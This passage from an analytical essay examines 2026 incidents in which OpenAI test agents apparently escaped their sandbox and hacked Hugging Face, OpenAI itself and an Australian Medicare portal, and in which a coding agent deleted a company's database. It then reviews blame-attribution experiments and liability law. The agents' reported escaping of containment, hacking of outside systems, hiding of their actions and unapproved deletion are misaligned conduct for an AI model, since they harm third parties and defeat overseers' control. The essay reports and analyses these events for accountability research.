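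Navaroli also compares the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password and got online before she had unpacked. She argues that nobody would say the child had escaped containment. But the comparison supports the other side as much as her own, because a child who gets online without permission has done something the adults didn't intend, and they should probably have been watching.

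Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, who co-wrote the 2016 *Nature* article on AI's blind spot, on the "accountability laundering" that worries these critics. The designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user each suggest that one of the others may be responsible. Crawford said this before the break-in, and OpenAI's conduct afterwards doesn't fit her description very well. Within a day of making the connection, the company said its models were responsible, and it never claimed that anyone else was running them.

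### The replies

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees with critics that treating models as if they had values and intentions can absolve the people who built them. But he argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour and still not have full control of them, and that the attack demonstrated both. He thinks calling the incident marketing, or insisting that software has no intentions, mainly lets people stop thinking about it.

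Newton's reply to the marketing theory is persuasive. OpenAI's models attacked a business partner, and law enforcement was involved before anyone at the company knew. Newton grants that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power. He doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm of looking unable to control them, though nobody has measured either effect.

The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* answers Cools's kind of objection. It concedes that the AI was, in a sense, only doing what OpenAI had told it to do, since it was trying to complete its task. But it argues that people who worry about rogue AI have long expected trouble to look like this. They fear a system that pursues the goal it was given by means nobody wanted, which it could do without malice or consciousness.

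Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that the behaviour itself is an important finding. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she writes that people in the industry had expected such an incident for years, and that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent one. If she is right, a more careful company would have had a smaller or later accident, but its agents would still have been inclined to cheat.

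Toner believes that AI systems themselves pose a danger, and Klonick thinks this belief misleads lawmakers. Yet a day apart, both pointed out that existing rules mostly don't cover what AI companies do with models before release, and both wanted companies to report incidents and let outsiders inspect their internal work. In Toner's case at least, concern about rogue AI led to a call for more scrutiny of companies.

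The fiercest argument about language followed the August reports. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote an essay describing three successive "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI, each rising from the remains of the one before. The first was the message board that OpenAI wiped in July, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third broke into OpenAI. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), the comparison was controversial but caught on because people could understand it. The agents' messages are in English, so they read like a conversation between people.

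In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the programmer Vivek Haldar objected to Patel's phrasing, such as saying that agents were "giddy with excitement" or "sacrificed themselves". He would have preferred the dry style of an air-crash report, and he considers the incident more a failure of systems than of the models' aims. The dry style is surely better for finding out what went wrong. The word "civilization" also suggests a lasting society with its own purposes, which is a strong claim to make about programs that were trying to pass a test.

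Patel's language is colourful, but he also noticed that METR had examined only the attack on Hugging Face, and that no outsider had looked into the later break-in at OpenAI, which he found more worrying. Readers who want the company to answer for its conduct should be glad that he raised this. Some of the drama also comes from the agents' own output. METR quotes one agent that wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board, and a writer can report that without claiming that the agent felt anything.

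Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI used the same phrase, which is why critics such as Meghan Houser suspect the company of changing the subject. But Cotra has no product to sell, and the phrase can still be accurate even though it suits OpenAI.

Playing down the incident can also suit a company. If the public accepts that Hugging Face was the victim of one badly run test, OpenAI can fix the test and carry on. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, and stresses repeatedly that customers get better safeguards and that the attack didn't affect their data. A company that wants people to regard the problem as solved would write this way. The "outlier" description is hard to reconcile with a METR report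 that, according to The Decoder, documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some of which involved leaving a sandbox or hiding what they had done.

### Whether negligence and loss of control exclude each other

The attack could have involved both a rogue AI and a careless company, although much of the dispute assumes it must be one or the other. An AI is rogue if it acts against its makers' intentions and beyond their control, whether or not they were careful.

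The agents meet the first condition fairly clearly. OpenAI wanted them to hack the targets it had set, and had built barriers to keep them away from everything else. Whether they meet the second is more debatable. From 8 to 19 July the agents worked outside the sandbox without anyone at OpenAI realising what they were doing. Once staff understood, they stopped the active tests within about a day and shut down nearly everything that used that family of models within a few days. So the agents were beyond OpenAI's control in the sense that nobody was watching them, but there is little sign that engineers tried to stop them and couldn't.

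"Rogue" is therefore defensible but misleading on its own, because it describes the agents' behaviour without explaining why they had the opportunity. "Control failure" omits the most unusual fact about this case, that the intruders were the company's own software and had chosen their own target. The term would apply equally to a company that had left a database open to the public. A fair headline would be something like "OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face after the company missed warnings".

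Each explanation also makes the other more serious. If AI agents were predictable tools, OpenAI could say that nobody had foreseen an attack on an outside company. The more reason its staff had to expect agents to break out, the worse it was to leave them unwatched. According to Newport, the *Financial Times* reported that people had warned OpenAI that its methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and that staff weren't surprised when one occurred. If the report is right, OpenAI's conduct looks negligent largely because it knew about the danger of rogue agents.

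## Whether blaming the AI reduces blame for the company

Heidy Khlaaf complains that autonomy is a "convenient framing" for OpenAI, and Meghan Houser complains about accountability sinks. Both complaints depend on the assumptions that describing a machine as if it had a will of its own leads people to blame the machine more, and that blaming the machine more leads them to blame the company less. Neither assumption is obviously true. Readers may discount a dramatic headline, and people bitten by a dog are usually angry with its owner too.

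Researchers have tested both assumptions in experiments, several of them in 2026. They varied how human an AI system sounded or how independently it acted, and asked people who was responsible when something went wrong. None of the experiments isolated the effect of the word "rogue".

### Whether human-sounding descriptions shift blame to the machine

The verbs used to describe an AI may lead readers to blame it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a verb such as "says" gives its subject a role. "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes ChatGPT a speaker, and readers may assume that a speaker means what it says. A verb such as "escaped" could make an AI agent a culprit in the same way. However, the review suggests that grammar may only strengthen people's existing habit of thinking of AI as human.

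*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports the most direct test, an experiment at New York University. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory articles. About half read about large language models and the rest about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix and Amazon.

The researchers wrote two versions of each set of articles, with the same content but different wording. For example, the anthropomorphic version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". In the articles on recommendation systems, the anthropomorphic version describes engines that influence what people buy, while the plain version describes companies that use the systems to do so. By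 mentioning the companies, the plain version does much of what critics of anthropomorphic language ask of journalists.

Before and after reading, participants judged six short cases in which somebody used AI and something went wrong. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer (the company that built the system or put it into use) and the AI system from most to least responsible.

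The wording made no detectable difference to any of the three rankings. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish between no effect and an effect the study was too small to find, so the researchers used Bayes factors, which can. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, in this case that wording has no effect and that it has some effect, probably a modest one.

For the developer's responsibility, the Bayes factor was 6.36 in favour of no effect, meaning the results were 6.36 times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has one. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 86% confident that wording has no effect. The researchers call a factor above 3 moderate evidence and one above 10 strong, and treat anything between one-third and 3 as inconclusive.

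The result depends partly on the effect size the researchers assumed. When they analysed the two technologies separately and assumed that any effect would be half as large, the factors for developer responsibility were inconclusive, at 2.60 for language models and 1.95 for recommendation systems. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a large immediate effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one. A small effect could still matter if people read such descriptions every day for years.

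A more serious limitation is that only the background reading differed, and all participants judged the same cases described in the same words. Critics of the word "rogue" object to how companies and journalists describe the incident itself, but the experiment did not compare anthropomorphic and plain descriptions of the same harm. Rankings can also miss a drop in blame, because a person who goes from furious with a developer to mildly annoyed may still rank it as the most responsible.

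A separate group of 97 people instead read warnings of disaster: a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The researchers included this group to check that one reading session could change anybody's mind.

The group held developers about as responsible as before, even though its average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor 147,324 in favour of a change) and its confidence in safety testing also fell. The developer's average rank went from 1.96 to 2.01, where 1 is the most responsible and 3 the least. The Bayes factor for this result was 3.27 in favour of no change, only just past the threshold for moderate evidence. It would take somebody from 50% to about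 77% confidence that nothing had changed.

The AI system's average rank went from 2.24 to 2.17, so people held it slightly more responsible. Both changes are in the direction critics would predict, but they are tiny. The developer's rank also slipped by 0.01 to 0.05 in the groups that read neutral articles, perhaps because people judged different cases before and after reading.

Warnings of catastrophe gave people a worse opinion of AI but barely changed their views on who should answer for its mistakes. There is little sign here that the warnings lead people to blame developers less. There is also no sign that they lead people to blame developers more, so these results don't support the argument that the two concerns reinforce each other.

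The people who read the warnings also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.67 is inconclusive by their own standard.

### Whether people who blame the machine spare its maker

The second assumption matters even if wording has no effect, because people may blame an AI system without being prompted by headlines. Whether blaming the AI reduces blame for the company seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question. Participants who rate each party separately can assign any amount of blame to each, but if they have to divide 100% of the fault, any share they give the AI leaves less for the other parties.

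*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants rated each party separately. All five were based on a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In the first, 50 people read that a user had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to do so by hacking a bank. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45.

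People will evidently blame a machine more than the person who gave it the task. But this doesn't show that they blame the company less, because the story didn't include the company that built the AI. Carro and Lagnado added the company in their fourth experiment. The table gives average blame ratings for five versions of the story.

| What happened in the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
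| The user ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI despite worrying test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI chose to hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| The AI chose to hack, and the story described it as a language model and a separate tool | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool | Not in the story |

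When the AI chose to commit the crime, a hack, people blamed the developer more than the AI (82 against 68). They blamed the AI much more than when the user had ordered the hack (68 against 49), but they did not blame the developer any less (82 against 78). The user's blame rating was 88 when the user ordered the hack and 36 when the AI chose it.

This is probably the best evidence that blaming an AI doesn't reduce blame for its developer, although the comparison is imperfect because the developer behaves differently in the two stories. In one, it knew its AI could suggest ways of attacking banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors, and in the other it failed to run adequate tests. People blamed the developer about equally in both, which is a little surprising, since knowingly releasing a dangerous product seems worse than failing to test it.

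Adding the developer to the story in which the AI chose to hack reduced blame for the user from 50 to 36, but did not significantly change blame for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a new human participant mainly affects how people judge the other humans. If so, blame shifts between the company and the user more than between either of them and the AI.

The last row of the table is less reassuring, because splitting the AI into two components reduced blame for the user from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing and participants could rate everyone as highly as they wished. Perhaps people blame each culprit less when there are more of them. Carro and Lagnado didn't test whether adding AI components also reduces blame for a developer, which would be worth knowing because a real incident may involve hundreds of agents.

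They also tried a story closer to the usual picture of rogue AI, in which the system starts to seek power and hacks the bank to increase its own influence. Participants blamed this AI no more than the one that had only chosen a criminal way to carry out a request (73 against 74), and they blamed the user no less. This suggests that a more alarming AI doesn't draw blame away from people, though this story also had no developer to blame.

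When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a man decided to hack the bank, people rated the man's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. So people do blame machines, but they seem to blame them less than they would blame a person for the same act, possibly because they assume somebody else controls the machine.

### Where the blame goes when the AI can't take it

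Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and gave each of them two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

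About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. Across all individual judgments, participants gave the AI some fault about 25% of the time.

Three participants gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript, a case in which an editor had put an author's unpublished work into an AI system. Their later responses differed widely.

| | Victim (the author) | Deployer | User (the editor) | AI |
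|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A gave all 15 of the AI's fault points to the company. B gave 7 to the company and split the other 8 between the author and the editor. C gave all 15 to the author and the editor, then moved another 10 points from the company to them. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that is first given to an AI and then passes to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

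Whether B's answer counts as leakage depends on the standard used. One possible standard is that a company should take on all of its machine's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. By that standard, B leaked 8 points and C leaked 25. Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%).

The other standard treats the AI as a fourth culprit who has left the room, so that the remaining three should keep their shares in proportion. At first they had 85% between them. Dividing each share by 0.85 gives 11.8% for the author, 47.1% for the company and 41.2% for the editor, which is B's answer after rounding. By this standard B didn't leak any blame, but C still did, because the author and the editor ended up with more than their proportional shares. Leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (The researchers had to drop two judgments that had given the AI all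 the fault, since there was nothing left to scale up.)

The 73% figure is therefore alarming only to someone who thinks the company should take the blame for everything its AI does, and Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that view. The 27% figure is harder to dismiss, because those people went beyond filling the responsibility gap left by the AI and blamed the user or the victim. The researchers compare this with the "moral crumple zone", the tendency to put too much responsibility on the human operator nearest to an automated system.

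The shift of blame from an AI to its user matters most when a company sells the AI to the public. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was running its own agents, so any blame that shifted to their user would have fallen on OpenAI.

Leakage is also different from the problem that worries critics of the word "rogue". Jurors are told that the AI can't be at fault, but newspaper readers can keep blaming it. If each participant's second answer is what he would have said had nobody ever offered him the AI as a culprit, then blaming the AI reduced the company's fault by 15 points in A's case and 7 in B's. C actually gave the company more fault when he could also blame the AI. So A, who showed no leakage, gave the first answer that best fits the distraction claim.

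That supposition may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that never saw the AI as an option, and people who have just given one set of percentages may stay close to them. Still, A's case suggests that some of the blame people assign to a machine returns to the company once someone explains that the machine can't be held liable. One participant reasoned that "if a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

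Other participants reasoned the way critics fear. In the lost-data case, one gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted important files without asking anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% of the fault but added that the AI could only delete files if the company's settings allowed it to. Both agreed that the AI deleted the files, but they disagreed about whether the deletion was also the company's act.

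Participants blamed the AI far more often in the two cases where the company had also contributed to the harm. They did so in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data, compared with 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. This may be because people who see fault in the technology blame both the product and the company. It may also be that blaming the AI reduces blame for the company in the cases where the company deserves it. The four cases differ in too many ways to tell from these figures which explanation is right.

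At the end of the mock-juror experiment, participants rated how well the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves, and how much those systems can feel pain and pleasure. Participants who saw AI as more humanlike in these ways were only slightly more likely to assign it more fault. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, and both could be due to chance.

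This fits the finding that anthropomorphic wording has little effect. If people who already think of AI as humanlike don't blame it much more than others do, a few human-sounding verbs are unlikely to make a large difference. But the ratings were crude, because they used only two questions for each kind of ability. Two-thirds of participants also gave the lowest possible score to both questions about feelings, which leaves little variation to correlate with blame.

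### Where the experiments conflict

Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the format of the question. When the AI had chosen to hack the bank, Carro and Lagnado's participants gave average blame ratings of 36 to the user, 68 to the AI and 82 to the developer. Converted into shares of a fixed total, those ratings would be 19%, 37% and 44%. If the AI were left out of the calculation, the developer's share would be 69%. The same opinions can therefore seem to show people blaming the company heavily when each party is rated separately, or the AI taking much of the company's blame when the ratings are expressed as shares.

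Dividing the fault is closer to what American juries often do when several parties cause one injury. Separate ratings are probably closer to ordinary anger, which doesn't have to add up to 100%. Neither format measures what people would do about their anger, such as cancelling a subscription or supporting a new law.

Other results conflict, and the format doesn't obviously explain why. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with short stories based on publicised AI failures. When the story described a moral violation, people attributed more wrongness to the AI, but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. This is closer to what the critics expect, but it doesn't show that the organisation got less blame.

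Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 paper by Joo that is better evidence for the critics. Joo found that people who perceive a mind in an AI system blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. This is hard to reconcile with the very weak correlations among the mock jurors. The two studies may differ in how they define a mind or in the kind of AI they cover. It also matters a great deal who the human is, since a person who uses an AI system at work is in a very different position from the company that built it.

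Research on self-driving cars is also inconsistent. In one experiment described by Nguyen and colleagues, people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when both had made a mistake. In another, they blamed automated drivers more in all the situations tested. Other research found that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expect developers to pay more. So people can blame a machine and still think its maker should pay.

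The experiments better support the idea that AI draws blame away from users than the idea that it draws blame away from companies. The evidence about companies is thinner because several of the experiments left the company out. What participants know about the company may also matter more than any choice of words. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the developer had skipped its safety tests or ignored the results, and people who know that will naturally blame the developer.

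News readers often don't know what the company knew beforehand. OpenAI's first admission about the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, left out the warnings of May and June. An account like that could protect a company even if it never described a machine in human terms, because people can't blame a company for a decision they haven't heard about. To test this, researchers would have to give two groups the same story about an AI agent and tell only one group what the company had known.

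## Whether companies answer in law for what their agents do

A company can't escape liability simply by proving that its AI agent did the damage, because nobody can fine or imprison a computer program. Blaming the agent helps the company only where the law also requires proof of what some person intended or knew. In those cases, if the agent acted independently, there may be no one who can be convicted of the crime.

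How much the accuser has to prove depends on the legal standard. Applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, the main ones would work roughly like this:

| Standard | What the accuser must prove | How strong the case against OpenAI looks |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | Someone at the company meant the agents to break in, or knew they were doing it | Very weak. OpenAI had built barriers to contain them, and its staff took a week to find out about the attack. |
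| Recklessness | Someone knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Arguable. Staff restarted the tests after agents had taken over an internal service. |
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and taken more care | Fairly strong. OpenAI missed warnings and didn't run a monitoring system it already had. |
| Strict liability | The agents caused the harm, however careful the company was | Very strong. OpenAI admits that they did it. |

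In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage. That is an argument about negligence, because the owner is at fault for not locking the cage. Courts have traditionally gone further with real tigers, holding owners strictly liable even if the cage was securely locked.

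### Why the hacking law fits badly

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff didn't know their agents were on Hugging Face's servers, so they could hardly have known that the agents had no permission to be there.

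Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession attached if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He is probably right, but the swap adds the very thing the prosecution lacks. An employee who breaks into a server has a guilty mind of his own, and his employer may have to answer for what he does at work. American law doesn't yet treat an agent that way, as the law professor Gabriel Weil pointed out in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

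Some lawyers still think a prosecution is possible. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a part of the CFAA that covers people who intentionally break into a computer and recklessly damage it. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off safeguards and leaves a skilled hacking agent with a link to the outside world. But the recklessness in that provision concerns the damage. The access still has to be intentional, so the provision fits a deliberate intruder better than a company that didn't intend its agent to break in.

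Their two precedents share a weakness, which is that both involved software meant to enter other people's computers or cars, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay out of Hugging Face. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. An appeal court upheld his conviction, although he may not have wanted the damage and the program had needed no further direction from him. In 2021 another court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote update to its customers' cars that had caused unintended damage.

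A ruling of 4 August between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns a different part of the offence. Perplexity sells an assistant that shops online for its users, and Amazon wanted to keep the assistant off its site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the appeal court called the assistant "a tool, not a person". The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably wasn't.

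This reasoning shifts responsibility for agents sold to the public towards the customer, much as some of the mock jurors did. It protects OpenAI less in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was itself the user. However, nobody told OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's users had told its assistant to go to Amazon. The ruling was also narrow. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court didn't decide whether a developer might control an agent closely enough to count as the one accessing a computer, or whether a developer could be liable under other laws.

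Companies may find it harder to plead ignorance after repeated incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. But a company can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing about a particular break-in, so his argument supports a claim of recklessness or negligence better than a charge of intentional access.

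An executive order that President Trump signed in June tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but only Congress could remove the word "intentionally" from the statute. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators". (The article gets the date of the Australian breach wrong, so its details need checking.) Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't bring a CFAA charge under the present statute. He also doubted that an amendment would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to apply to any technology.

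Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives a more ordinary reason to expect no charges: the agents did little real damage. It also quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors might be more eager to bring charges if the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory. That is speculation, but if it is true, politics protects the companies at least as much as any belief that machines are autonomous.

### Claims for compensation

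Someone who sues for compensation has less to prove than a prosecutor and can usually rely on negligence. The CFAA also allows civil suits, but only over violations of the Act, so the person suing must still prove intent.

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves against a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. An opinion piece in Common Dreams welcomes the law but notes that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others share the fault.

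Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI couldn't argue that the agents had acted by themselves, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the attack. It could also blame Hugging Face's security. If the court put a fifth of the fault on Hugging Face, Hugging Face would recover $800,000 of a $1 million loss.

Talk of rogue AI could matter a good deal in deciding whether harm was foreseeable, and it probably hurts the companies. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", a description that would suit a legal defence. But its chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and the company had reportedly been warned of just such an incident. A jury might reasonably ask why OpenAI was surprised. Ryan Calo, the law professor who co-wrote the 2016 article on AI's blind spot, told AFP that proving foreseeability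 "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Companies can still blame one another under AB 316. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running an Anthropic model deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but it found a stray access token that allowed it to delete live data, and the cloud provider's system didn't ask for confirmation. In a Californian court, PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and the cloud provider couldn't blame the agent, but each could blame the other three companies.

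The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, according to a commentary in SC Media. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date.

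The directive would have done little for the victims of 2026 even if it had applied earlier. It lets individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't claim. It also covers only products on the market, which probably excludes a model still in internal testing. The directive is likely to matter more to users injured by an AI product than to companies hacked by someone else's test agent.

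The SC Media commentary argues that debates about AI escaping control distract from the humans who misuse it or deploy it carelessly. It proposes making both developers and deployers liable for negligence. People who worry about rogue AI could accept that proposal without changing their views.

### The Medicare case

In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending at the company's request. It was an internal agent without the usual public safeguards. It tried but failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

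Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the breach after the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review its agents' past behaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia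 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news summary partly compiled by AI. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

The government wasn't quick either. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until the 19th. The official in charge of the agency's cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to the public on 24 September and criticised OpenAI's delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other government sites, including the institute's, seemed "entirely normal". That is hard to reconcile with the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data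 from the institute's site.

In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. They acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the incident. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027, make incident reporting mandatory, and create a regulator that can impose penalties.

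Australia will also consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*, a developer could be guilty if its model did harm that the developer hadn't taken reasonable measures to prevent. Prosecutors would have to prove what precautions the company took, but not what it intended. This would close the gap in the American hacking law, though so far it is only an idea for officials to study.

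OpenAI will probably face no consequences in Australia. The federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, which had called the breach "obviously unacceptable", could presumably have reported it. Head Topics states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question.

The breach was minor compared with other recent ones in Australia. In July, for example, a breach at the energy company Origin exposed the card and bank details of around 900,000 current and former customers. If an ordinary hacker had taken a few files from an ageing statistics portal, the theft probably would not have led to a national review and plans for a regulator. The tabled documents support this, since officials rated the incident "low impact" but flagged it as sensitive because of the extensive media coverage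 of AI security incidents. Alarm about AI agents probably brought the company more scrutiny than the damage alone would have.

### Inquiries without penalties

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, gave the most direct official response in Washington to the word "rogue". On 25 September he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and suggested that developers who instruct agents would be liable for the harm those agents cause, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He also thought the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches might cover AI developers. That could matter in cases like the Medicare one, where the developer withheld the news for weeks.

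Ferguson's factual claims are weaker than his conclusion. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies had claimed their agents broke loose, but that audit trails showed the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". Nobody has produced an instruction to attack Hugging Face or Medicare, so a company could answer him by showing that it gave no such order. It would be safer to hold the company responsible for giving an agent dangerous abilities and supervising it badly, because that responsibility doesn't depend on whether the agent obeyed.

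His record also suggests that he wouldn't hold developers liable for everything. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought a provider was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to break the law. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that he also argued in this dissent that the FTC must prove substantial injury that people couldn't avoid before it can act against "unfair" practices. Such injury would be difficult to show for the Medicare breach, which doesn't seem to have exposed anyone's records.

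The FTC is nevertheless investigating the industry. It plans to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about possible dangers to consumers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the summer's alarm did not prompt it.

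Hawley's Senate inquiry is easier to connect to the alarm because he opened it in September over that attack. When he questioned FBI Director Kash Patel, Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that approach, the FBI would be unlikely to pursue a developer who was only careless. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

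Mills reports that California's attorney general has also opened an inquiry, though this seems to be unconfirmed, and that nobody had brought criminal charges by mid-October. Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, said at the end of July that it wouldn't take legal action for the time being. None of these inquiries in the United States or Australia seems to have led to a fine, a charge or a judgment against a company over its agents' break-ins.

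Critics could fairly say that the companies have so far avoided legal consequences, but fear of rogue AI is a poor explanation for that. Hacking laws require intent, the damage was small, and the main victims haven't sued or reported a crime. The fear seems to have increased the demand for accountability. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes an "unlikely coalition" that has formed since July around the idea that companies should be legally responsible when their systems go rogue.

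Even an inquiry that ends without a penalty can reveal facts that a company would rather keep private. METR's investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them, but the FTC can demand documents and testimony, and a company that refuses has to justify its refusal to a judge.

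## Whether safety concerns hide or expose company misconduct

An investigator who can demand a company's documents still has to know what to ask for, and usually learns that from an employee, a reporter or somebody the company has harmed. If concern about rogue AI hides misconduct, it probably does so by making these people less likely to notice wrongdoing, less willing to report it or easier to ignore. The concern could also help expose misconduct, since many of the people who fear the technology work for the companies that build it.

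### Six cases

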